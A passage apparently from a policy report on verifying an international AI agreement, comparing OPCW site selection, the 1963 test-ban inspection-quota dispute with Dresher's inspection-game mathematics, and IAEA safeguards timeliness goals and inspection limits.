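States that want visits to follow risk can point out that there are few visits, and that each one to a plant that scores 1 could have gone to a plant with the equipment and chemicals to make a weapon. If the OPCW still has about 4,278 inspectable OCPFs and 22% of them are highly relevant, there are about 940 highly relevant plants. Sending all 130 of the 2025 visits to them would give each a 14% chance of a visit in a year. If only 40% of the visits went to them, as in the 2022 plan, the chance would be 5.5%.

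The case for choosing plants by risk is weaker because every state knows how the OPCW calculates the score. If inspectors visited only high-relevance plants, a government planning a violation could use one of the other 3,300 and face no routine visit. Most of the relevant plants are probably in a few large states, so the ceiling would also prevent full targeting. Raising the share above 40% would probably still improve the chance of detection, as long as every plant kept some chance of a visit.

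States that want visits spread widely have a practical argument as well as one about fairness. An inspection tests whether a government collects accurate declarations and can receive inspectors at short notice, and a state that goes many years without one may lose the ability to do either. A state with a small chemical industry can also commit violations, as Syria did. But Syria's case only weakly supports wider OCPF visits, because much of the evidence came from military and undeclared sites that the draw would not have reached.

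Inspections can cover many states without using up many visits. Reaching 60% of 79 states takes 48 inspections a year, at one per state. Keeping the gap between visits to any state below eight years takes only about ten a year. If the OPCW made 200 inspections a year, it could meet both guidelines and still choose where to send about 150 of them on other grounds. S/962 uses far more inspections for geographical spread, because the geographical half of its calculation applies to every OCPF visit, including those to states already inspected that year.

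Another position is that the OPCW should concentrate on plants that make the chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules. The schedules are the only ranking of risk that every member accepted by joining, whereas the Secretariat devised A15 itself. Plants that declare Schedule 2 chemicals also already handle weapons ingredients. Inspections have moved partly in this direction since 2015, with more visits to Schedule 2 plants and fewer to OCPFs.

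The case for inspecting OCPFs is that inspectors already know the Schedule 2 plants well, so a government with something to hide would have good reason not to use them. Some OCPFs have equipment that could make scheduled chemicals, and most of them are likely to go decades without an inspection. A government could object to A15 as a measure of that risk and still accept that the risk exists.

Complaints about repeat visits are understandable too. An inspection takes up staff time and exposes commercial information, and a company that has already passed one may ask why inspectors are returning when thousands of other plants have never been inspected. Because the square roots also apply to pool D, a given plant is more likely to be revisited if it is in a state with few inspected plants, although states with many plants receive the most visits in total.

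Reducing the number of repeats could lead a plant's owners to treat the first inspection as the last. If inspectors had visited half of the 4,278 OCPFs, the 16 repeats in the 2022 plan would have given each of those plants less than a 1% chance of another visit that year. A minimum gap of two or three years would address the complaint about quick returns, but owners would then know when their plant was safe from routine inspection. In 2019 the OPCW made quick returns less likely but still possible, which seems the better compromise.

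Public statements in 2025 and 2026 dealt more with the number of inspections than with how to distribute them. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* supported a return to 241 inspections, as India's statement had. It also welcomed the Industry Cluster's work to strengthen verification. At the same session, in March 2026, Ambassador Mohamed Basri of Morocco reported on informal consultations about industry issues. The agenda in the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) had no separate item on site selection.

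A return to 241 inspections would ease the dispute only slightly. The additional OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections would have to go to states that have not reached their ceiling. Most of those states have few uninspected plants, so many of the inspections would be repeat visits, which some members already dislike.

### Writing a selection rule after a treaty is signed

The Convention's negotiators set a fixed limit of 20 visits a year to any one state and left the selection weights for later. The Director-General could therefore revise the weights in 2007, 2011 and 2019 without changing the treaty, but he could not change the limit as some states came to have many hundreds of plants. If the annex had set the maximum at three plus 5% of a state's plants, with no fixed limit, a state with 1,000 plants could receive up to 53 visits a year. If an AI agreement set its limit only as a percentage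 of sites, the limit would rise with the number of sites, although states expecting to host many would probably resist this.

A temporary rule can also reduce the pressure to agree on a permanent one. Once inspections were running under S/641, they could continue without a further agreement. Each government could also estimate how many visits its own companies would receive under any proposed formula, and those that did well under the existing method had little reason to accept another. Before a treaty is signed, governments know less about how a formula will affect them, and they can trade concessions on site selection for concessions elsewhere in the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has had a similar dispute over how differently to treat states.

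A later rule for choosing which plants to inspect can use only the information that states have agreed to declare. The 2011 consultations ruled out asking for more, so the OPCW could change the weight it gave to production ranges and product groups but could not add, for example, details of a plant's equipment. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need to decide what makes a site worth inspecting before they settled the declaration forms. Otherwise the inspectorate might have to rank data centres by whatever information states found easiest to disclose.

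Settling everything in advance would also be risky, because a formula written before the first inspection could prove badly wrong and would be hard to change once it was in the treaty. It would be safer for the treaty to set a minimum number of visits per state, a minimum chance of selection for every site, and a default formula for the remaining visits. The inspectorate could revise the formula's weights as it learned from inspections, and the default would stay in force if members failed to agree on a replacement. At the OPCW, a minimum number of visits per state would have made the guideline on states binding. It would have taken up about 48 visits a year and left the Secretariat free to allocate most of the rest by risk.

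## The 1963 test-ban talks and the mathematics of rationed inspections

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating how many on-site inspections a year would verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required on-site inspections. In the same years, mathematicians began to study how an inspector should use a small, fixed number of visits. Their work shows how much difference four extra inspections could make, and why the answer depends on judgements that can't be made by mathematics alone.

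### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers could record an underground explosion from far away, but the signal often looked like that of an earthquake. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, scientists from eight Eastern and Western countries estimated in 1958 that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas would be indistinguishable from a deep explosion of about five kilotons (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). An on-site inspection would send a team to the site of an unidentified event to find out whether it had been a nuclear test.

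In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, against an American suggestion of 20, and in November 1961 it withdrew the offer, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, partly because Soviet officials mistakenly believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections would be acceptable. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The two sides had talked informally and without an interpreter, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US government history of the talks. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that eight to ten was already a large cut from the 12 to 20 Washington had previously wanted, and that he had hoped for an equal move from the Soviet side.

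In February 1963, the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded to seven. Its delegate told the disarmament conference in Geneva that this was "a forward move to meet the Soviet position", according to a United Nations record of the meeting. A 2026 article in the American national security publication War on the Rocks argues that both the Soviet figure of three and the American figure of seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

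The record mostly supports this view. Khrushchev told Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and was offering two or three visits only to reach an agreement. His negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko argued that the earlier American quotas "had no foundation", since Washington had just cut them in half, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The Americans did have technical reasons for wanting some inspections. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, officials saw no prospect of identifying a given event as an explosion by seismic means alone. But seismology could at best estimate how many events would remain unidentified, not how many of them a government needed to check.

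Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how Soviet and American experts split along national lines even over the seismology, including instruments, theories and data. A 1973 Senate speech in the Congressional Record noted enormous advances in identifying explosions from a distance, but no change in the American position on inspections since 1963. Better instruments should have lowered the American figure of seven inspections if it had been a technical result.

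A compromise on five inspections might not have saved the full ban, because the negotiators also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the number and location of seismic stations. When the final round opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections at all. The treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the United States began preparing more powerful underground tests the following month.

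### Dresher's inspection game

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American research organisation RAND, had studied the problem a year earlier. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), he asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a larger number of periods or events. He treated the problem as a game between the inspector and the state under inspection (the inspectee).

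The game lasts n periods, for example months, and the inspector has m visits. The inspectee may violate once, in any period, or not at all. It sees every visit, so it knows how many are left. A visit in the same period as the violation always detects it and ends the game. The inspector scores +1 for a detected violation, −1 for an undetected one and 0 if the inspectee complies throughout. The inspectee's score is the negative of the inspector's. The value of the game, v(n, m), is the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as they can.

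If no visits are left, the inspectee can violate safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. If the inspector has a visit for every remaining month, the inspectee complies and the value is 0. In all other cases both sides choose at the same time each month, with these results for the inspector:

| | Inspectee complies this month | Inspectee violates this month |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
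| Inspector stays away | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The smallest interesting case has two months and one visit. If the inspector follows a fixed plan that the inspectee can guess, the inspectee violates in the month without a visit, and the inspector scores −1.

Suppose instead that the inspector visits in the first month with probability p. If the inspectee complies that month, the inspector's average score is −p, because a violation will follow in the second month whenever the visit has gone. If the inspectee violates in the first month, the average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The inspectee will pick whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making them equal:

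−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3 and v(2, 1) = −1/3

Choosing at random reduces the inspector's expected loss from 1 to 1/3 without adding a visit.

The same step solves longer games. Setting the average score for compliance equal to 2p − 1 and eliminating p gives the recursion

v(n, m) = [v(n − 1, m) + v(n − 1, m − 1)] ÷ [2 + v(n − 1, m) − v(n − 1, m − 1)]

For three months and one visit, this gives (−1/3 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1/3 + 1) = −1/2. Dresher also found a formula that gives any value directly. Writing C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things from n, it is

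v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

With three visits in 12 months, the value is −165 ÷ (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) = −165/299, or about −0.55. With seven, it is −330/3,302, or about −0.10.

| Visits in 12 months | Value to the inspector | Chance of a visit in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.85 | 8% |
| 3 | −0.55 | 22% |
| 5 | −0.29 | 35% |
| 7 | −0.10 | 45% |
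| 10 | −0.003 | 49.9% |

In this game, increasing the visits from three to seven improves the inspector's score by 0.45, while increasing them from seven to ten improves it by less than 0.10. On these figures, Washington gave up little by lowering its demand from ten to seven and would have given up far more by accepting three.

### From months to seismic events

The months in this example stand for unidentified seismic events. Under the proposed test ban, each inspection would have followed such an event, so inspectors would have had to choose which events to investigate. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, these events might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year, even if the parties ignored everything below five kilotons.

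Dresher's formula works for events as well as months, and the result depends heavily on the number of events. With 20 events a year, three inspections give a value of −0.72 and seven give −0.37. With 100 events, the values are −0.94 and −0.86, so a violator would have little to fear from either quota.

Those figures probably understate how effective the inspectors would have been, because the events were not all alike. Kennedy pointed out that an unidentified event in an area without earthquakes would be highly suspicious. Inspectors could have saved their visits for such events. They would also have arrived after the event and looked for traces, whereas in the monthly game a visit has to coincide with the violation. Routine visits by an AI inspectorate would be closer to the monthly game, while visits prompted by anomalies such as unexplained power use would be closer to the seismic case.

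### Why an inspector would announce the odds

Dresher's inspector adjusts the odds of a visit as the year goes on. With three visits for 12 months, the chance is 22% in the first month. If the inspector goes that month, the chance falls to 16% in the second, and if not, it rises to 24%. The inspectee can know all these percentages and still not know when the next visit will come.

An inspector can gain by publishing the odds of inspection and promising to follow them. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noted that only the inspector can make such an announcement. The inspectee has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this "leadership" and treat it as a natural part of inspection.

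The advantage appears when the scores are more realistic. A detected violation is better for the inspector than an undetected one, but worse than compliance, because the treaty failed to prevent it. Suppose that in the game with two months and one visit, the inspector scores −0.5 for a detected violation instead of +1. An inspector who expected compliance in the first month would save the visit, and the inspectee, foreseeing this, would be tempted to violate. Without an announcement, the inspectee violates in the first month with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average score is −2/3.

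Now suppose that the inspector commits to a one-in-three chance of a visit in the first month. The inspectee gains nothing by violating then, and odds slightly above one in three would make compliance strictly better. It complies in the first month, and the inspector's expected loss falls by half, to 1/3. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the inspector as spinning a roulette wheel with known odds and obeying the result. The inspector has to make the visit even when it looks pointless, because the announced odds would no longer deter violations if an inspectorate could quietly skip a costly or diplomatically awkward visit.

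The remaining loss comes from the fixed quota. Under the announced rule, the inspectee complies while the inspector has visits left and violates as soon as they run out. The chance that the inspector will use the last visit with at least a month to go is 55% with three visits in 12 months and 10% with seven. The chemical weapons treaty has the same weakness on a small scale, since an OCPF that has received its maximum of two inspections in a year can expect no more routine visits until the following year.

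Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. If each month had a 50% chance of a visit, whatever had happened before, visits would average six a year. On Dresher's scoring, a violation in any month would then have an expected value of zero for the violator, so an average of six visits would do better than a fixed seven. The inspectorate would need a flexible budget, because about 2% of years would have ten or more visits. A government that wants a firm limit on foreign inspectors, as Khrushchev did, would probably refuse.

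### When a violation does not pay

Dresher gave an undetected violation and a detected one equal weight, but a real violator's gain and loss can differ enormously. Let b be the gain from an undetected violation and c the loss if inspectors detect it, both measured against compliance. A violation does not pay when

detection probability ≥ b ÷ (b + c)

Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition in *Applications of Inspection Games*. In Dresher's game, b and c are both 1, so the threshold is 50%. The chance of a visit in the first month approaches 50% as the quota grows, but does not reach it while there are fewer visits than months.

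If a developer would save a few weeks by slightly exceeding a training limit, but would lose nine times as much if inspectors found out, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A single visit with a 20% chance of finding the violation would be more than enough. If a government thinks a secret training run would gain it 99 times what it would lose by getting caught, the threshold is 99%. Inspectors would need 21 independent visits to reach it if each had a 20% chance of finding the violation, or seven if each had a 50% chance.

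The OPCW's visits to OCPFs illustrate how infrequent inspections depend on large penalties to deter violations. With a 3% yearly chance of a visit, routine inspection can deter a one-year violation only if the loss from being caught is at least about 32 times the gain from going undetected, even if inspectors detect the violation whenever they visit.

If a lead in AI is worth almost any penalty, the threshold approaches 100% and no realistic number of visits will meet it. Negotiators would have to increase the loss or reduce the gain, and the gain depends partly on how soon inspectors find the violation.

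The condition also assumes that detection takes the gain away. If inspectors discover a banned training run after it has finished, the state may still have the model. It then keeps b even when caught, and the threshold becomes b ÷ c, where c is only the penalty. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter. Avenhaus analyses a related case in which a violator's gain grows until inspectors detect the violation. If the gain is 2 a month and the penalty is 12, a violation that inspectors stop after a year brings a net gain of 12, but one they stop after five months brings a net loss of 2. Earlier detection can therefore make up for a weaker penalty.

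A government that expects a decisive lead may not join. War on the Rocks argues that the leading state would have no incentive to accept monitoring if a large enough lead brought a lasting advantage. Reciprocal monitoring is more plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. Even then, a technical breakthrough after the treaty was signed could persuade a member that it had much more to gain by cheating, and the inspection quota that deterred it at the start might then be too small.

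### Unknown payoffs, false alarms and doubtful punishment

Inspectors do not know how a foreign government values a violation, so the table shows the inspectee's expected gain in the 12-month game at different stakes. The figures come from von Stengel's general formula, with an undetected violation worth 1.

| Loss from detection, compared with the gain | Expected gain with 3 visits | Expected gain with 7 visits |
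|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Equal | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Ten times | 0.05 | Almost 0 |

Three inspections with a heavy penalty for violations deter better than seven with a penalty equal to the violator's gain. Two governments could therefore accept the same mathematics and still disagree about the number of inspections, because one thought exposure would hurt the violator more. Von Stengel also shows that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its gain, the best probabilities for the inspector to use are the same however many violations the inspectee plans, and whether or not earlier ones succeeded. An inspector who doesn't know about past violations can therefore still use them.

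False alarms raise the detection probability needed for deterrence, because a state that risks punishment either way has less reason to comply. Avenhaus includes them by subtracting the expected loss they cause from the value of compliance. In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, suppose a compliant state has a 20% chance of being falsely accused and would lose 5 if it were. Its expected loss is 1, and the required detection probability doubles from 10% to 20%. More sensitive checks may catch more violations, but they can also produce more false alarms. An AI inspectorate would have this problem with gaps in activity logs, which could come from a secret training run or from a fault in the logging software.

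The loss c is also limited to the punishment that other states are willing to impose. If they punish one detected violation in three, an announced loss of 9 has an expected value of 3, and the threshold in the same example rises from 10% to 25%. The 1963 treaty let its members withdraw, and a state that has already decided to race for a lead in AI may not see the end of an agreement as much of a loss. War on the Rocks proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. This would reduce disputes, but could not guarantee that anyone would act against a powerful state.

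What happens after detection also changes the best timing. With one visit for 20 periods, Dresher's inspector uses it in the first period with probability 1/21, or about 5%. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis let the violator act in every period and continue after being caught. If the violator loses half as much from each act of compliance as from the penalty, their inspector should use the only visit in the first period half the time. An inspectorate would need to know whether a detected violation ends the agreement or only brings a fine before it could calculate the odds.

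Real inspections can also be less random than the model requires. Avenhaus applied a similar model to ticket checks on Munich's public transport and found that the actual rate of checks was close to the model's optimum. Yet fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, when under the model they should have covered all of it. One reason he gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Inspectors' visa applications and hotel bookings could similarly warn an AI operator.

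### What each inspection exposes

In Dresher's game, nothing discourages the inspector from asking for more visits. In the real talks, Khrushchev thought that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled to a site, and conceded that a suspicious event might occur at a sensitive defence installation.

War on the Rocks applies the same concern to AI, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a crisis. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the computing job. From these they could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading developer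 organises its research.

A simple addition to Dresher's game shows how this could produce a dispute like the one in 1963. Suppose that two states inspect each other equally often over 12 months, and that each visit does the host a fixed amount of harm by exposing secrets. The third visit improves the inspector's score by 0.144, the fourth by 0.136, the seventh by 0.084 and the eighth by 0.056. A government that rates this harm at 0.14 would want three visits, and one that rates it at 0.08 would want seven. A secretive state and a more open one could therefore reach different numbers without either misjudging the risk of cheating, although neither government in the 1963 dispute made such a calculation.

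Optimists reply that technology can reduce how much inspections expose. Satellites and remote sensors can observe some activity without anyone entering a building, and future chips might use cryptography to confirm how an operator has used them without revealing the training process. If each check revealed less, governments could accept more of them.

War on the Rocks accepts this but warns that AI also makes harmless-looking data more revealing. A series of simple compliance reports could show the pace of a developer's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better systems. The article therefore calls for "filterability": a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It concedes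 that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

The objection seems stronger against continuous streams of data than against a modest increase in visits. A test-ban inspection would usually have taken foreigners to a new part of the Soviet Union, so each one could expose something different. AI inspectors would often return to the same declared data centres. If they checked only chip identifiers, a second visit would reveal little more about the site, but a new random sample would give them another chance of finding a violation. Governments might therefore accept more visits if the treaty strictly limited what inspectors could see on each one. Those limits would be harder to maintain when inspectors check how a site uses its chips, because the workload changes between visits and is often what the developer most wants to protect.

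## How the IAEA chooses and times nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides how often to inspect by estimating how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to discover missing material in roughly that time. The OPCW's members instead approve a number of inspections each year in a budget. The IAEA's budget is also limited, but its method lets members see when an inspection is late.

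### From one weapon to a visiting schedule

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify it. The main violation inspectors look for is diversion, the secret removal of declared material for a weapon. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, including manufacturing losses. This is 8 kg of plutonium. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg in less enriched uranium.

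The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components if it had already built and tested everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". The IAEA uses this rule to set a timeliness goal for each kind of material.

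| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | 1 month | 12 |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | 4 |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year | 1 |

Inspection intervals only approximately match conversion times. A state could convert plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, so if it diverted the metal just after a monthly check, it could finish almost three weeks before the next one. Weekly checks would close most of this gap but would require 52 visits a year.

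The IAEA could not meet its one-month goal in Iran after it withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, following Israeli and US attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That much uranium could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. On 30 July the IAEA reminded Iran of the goal and told it that the check was overdue.

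Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities that autumn, but Iran did not let them into others, even with 14 days' notice. In February 2026 a new military conflict stopped all inspections. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors in June that inspectors had just returned to the Bushehr power plant but had visited no other declared facility in the latest reporting period. By then, the monthly check on the highly enriched uranium was about 11 months late.

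The goal could not get inspectors into the country, but it gave other governments a clear measure of how serious the gap had become. An OCPF inspection, by contrast, is never overdue, no matter how long the site has gone without one.

### Limits on the time inspectors can spend

States also wanted protection from excessive inspection. According to an early article in the IAEA's bulletin, agreements set a maximum inspection effort, while the actual number, length and intensity of inspections depend on factors such as the form of the material and the quality of national controls. The IAEA's model agreement sets the maximum in inspector-days. An inspector-day is one inspector's access to a facility for up to eight hours.

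A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is

maximum inspector-days a year = 30 × √E, or 450 if that is greater

where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. A plant handling 900 kg of plutonium could therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days a year, and one handling 3,600 kg up to 1,800.

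The IAEA's limit on inspection applies to each facility and rises with the amount of nuclear material there, so a state that builds another plant must accept more inspection. The OPCW instead has a ceiling of 20 visits per state. An AI agreement could follow the IAEA and limit inspector-days at each site, with a higher limit for sites that have more computing power.

### What the IAEA does in a year

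The IAEA reports its work in a yearly Safeguards Statement. In 2025, inspectors made almost 3,000 "in-field verifications" at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations with nuclear material, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations. The average fell from about 2.3 verifications per location in 2024 to about 2.1 in 2025.

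An average OCPF receives 0.03 OPCW inspections a year, so the nuclear rate is about 70 times as high. This slightly overstates the nuclear rate, because the total in an IAEA leaflet with data for 2018 includes other activities. These include checks that a plant matches its declared design and "complementary accesses", in which inspectors look for signs of undeclared activity, sometimes at places that hold no nuclear material.

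In 2023, the latest year with an available figure, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is a little under five days per verification. The IAEA had about 275 inspectors in 2018. If the number was similar in 2023, each spent an average of about 51 days on site that year. Much of the remaining work takes place in offices and laboratories, and the agency has about 2,500 employees in total, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026).

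The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. Dividing this by the amount of work gives approximate costs:

| Measure | Amount of work | Approximate cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Verification in the field | 3,000 a year | €50,000 |
| Day in the field | 14,000 a year | €11,000 |
| Location under safeguards | 1,400 | €107,000 a year |

These figures exclude voluntary contributions, which also pay for equipment and experts. Even so, a verification appears to cost less than half as much as the OPCW's €116,000 per industry visit. One reason is that inspectors can do several verifications on one trip. In autumn 2025, for example, they carried out seven at four facilities on a single site in Tehran.

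The money also pays for checks that continue between visits. In 2025 the IAEA maintained almost 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. If the seal is intact, inspectors may not need to measure the contents again.

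### Inspections at short notice

A timeliness goal sets the longest time allowed between checks, but the dates need not be predictable. Under the model agreement, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most others. It can also make some routine inspections without notice, choosing the dates at random.

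Random visits are useful at plants that make fuel from low-enriched uranium because material is constantly arriving and leaving, and inspectors who come only on announced dates never see most of it. One solution is a "mailbox" scheme, in which the operator regularly records what the plant has received, produced and prepared for shipment in a secure system that does not allow changes to earlier entries. The plant then keeps the declared items on site for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive at short notice, open the mailbox and choose items to measure, so the operator has to declare everything without knowing whether anyone will check it.

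If a plant holds each day's output for ten days, inspectors would need 37 visits a year to have a chance to measure everything. With six random visits at least ten days apart, they could check any item from about 60 days' output, or 16% of the year's production. Six announced visits could cover the same amount, but an operator planning a diversion would know which 60 days to avoid.

The size of a significant quantity also helps inspectors. In fuel enriched to 4%, a significant quantity (75 kg of uranium-235) amounts to almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium, or about four fuel assemblies for a common type of reactor. If the operator diverted them one at a time, months apart, and covered each with a false entry, six random visits would have about a 50% chance of coinciding with at least one false entry. If the operator took all four on the same day, the chance would be only 16%. To detect the diversion,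 inspectors would still have to select and measure the right items.

Random visits can also replace part of a regular schedule. At a power reactor, the three-month goal for spent fuel requires four checks a year. The IAEA can extend this goal to a year where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Spent fuel is of little use for a weapon without a plant to extract the plutonium, and the IAEA has found no sign of a secret one in such a state. For a state with 20 reactors, the extension would cut the schedule from 80 visits a year to 20. Adding five random visits would bring the total to 25, which is 69% fewer than 80, and each reactor would have a 25% chance of an unexpected visit that year.

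At enrichment plants, inspectors do much of their work outside the halls where the centrifuges run, because the centrifuges' design is both a commercial secret and a proliferation risk. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology agreed to let inspectors into these halls within two hours of a request, on a limited number of unannounced visits a year. An operator that had rearranged the pipes to make highly enriched uranium would struggle to put them back in that time.

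Two hours would be far too long for a similar check at a data centre, because an operator could stop a prohibited training run and load a permitted job in minutes. An AI inspectorate would gain more from the mailbox, because an operator that had to declare each job when it started could not invent an innocent one after inspectors arrived. Keeping enough data from each job for inspectors to rerun part of it would be the equivalent of keeping fuel on site.

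### The dispute over treating states differently

For many years the IAEA applied much the same inspection criteria to similar facilities wherever they were. This treated states equally but sent most inspectors to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada. Inspections also concentrated on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to buildings they had visited. Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's Board asked the Director General to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, according to an IAEA (2013) report.

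The IAEA uses a "state-level approach", in which it plans inspections for a country as a whole. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) describes the current procedure. Staff first identify every plausible route by which the state could acquire material for a weapon. It could divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or combine these steps. They then estimate how long each route would take. Routes that would take two years or less are "near term", and those that would take five years or more are "long term".

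The IAEA sets higher detection goals for routes to weapons material that are short or that involve the most sensitive material or processes. It sets a performance target for each step on a route, and a group of specialists on the country decides which checks would meet the targets and how often to make them. A state with an enrichment plant will usually need more inspection than one with a small research reactor, because it could make weapons material sooner.

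Russia led the objections when members began debating the approach in 2012. Its diplomats complained that the Secretariat had developed the idea without the Board's approval. They also argued that tailoring effort to each state would let political opinions into a technical system, and that governments could use secret intelligence to direct inspectors at their rivals. The original plans gave critics some grounds for concern, because they included factors such as how well a state cooperated with the IAEA, which two officials could easily judge differently.

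In 2014 the Secretariat replied that the approach gave inspectors no new legal rights and relied on objective factors. The 2025 procedure also standardises the technical estimates. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, helped the IAEA define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. The Secretariat says it can "differentiate between States without discrimination" by basing goals on each state's technical capabilities and safeguards agreement, and on the IAEA's past conclusions.

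These changes address the complaint about arbitrary judgement better than the complaint about control. Two teams using the same standard times should reach similar results, but the Secretariat still writes the internal instructions that turn those results into inspection targets. Any OPCW member can work out a plant's A15 score from its declaration, but an IAEA member cannot fully check another state's inspection plan in this way. However, the secrecy makes it harder for a government planning a violation to identify the routes that receive the least attention.

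The refined method has had little effect on the number of inspections so far. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied it to 45 states in which it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. For almost all of them, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. The IAEA acknowledges that the method had to fit within existing resources. Its technical goals therefore influence where inspectors go more than how many inspections the agency can carry out, so the IAEA differs less from the OPCW than it first appears.

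The objection to intelligence from other governments is harder to answer. The IAEA's statute invites members to supply information they think would be useful, and the agency's own satellite images and trade data cannot reveal everything. In 1993 the Secretariat showed the Board American satellite photographs that suggested North Korea was hiding nuclear waste sites. The photographs supported the IAEA's own sample results, which did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced.

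Ten years later, the IAEA received documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Its staff found that they were forged, and the Director General reported this to the United Nations Security Council less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq. The case supports Russia's warning that intelligence can be false, but also shows that an inspectorate can expose a false claim if it has its own analysts and obtains the original evidence.

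An inspectorate can use intelligence to decide where to look, provided that it bases any accusation on evidence it has collected or tested itself. In 2018 Israel, an enemy of Iran, publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. The IAEA did not have to rely on Israel's word, because its inspectors took samples there the following year and found uranium particles that Iran had not declared.

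Even this rule does not settle the argument about bias, because a state with powerful enemies will attract more tips and therefore more inspections. In a 2026 note published in ILNA's *اجرای پادمان در ایران تعلیق نشده است*, Iran complained that pressure from certain states had prevented the IAEA from acting professionally and impartially. An inspectorate can reduce the problem by requiring the same standard of evidence from every government and making enough routine visits that do not depend on tips.

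### Applying the method to AI

For an AI agreement, the most useful part of the IAEA's method is its goal of detecting a violation within a set time. The largest training run that the agreement permits corresponds most closely to a significant quantity, and the time a site would need to exceed that limit corresponds most closely to conversion time. The table uses the H100 chips from earlier examples, running at 40% of their peak speed.

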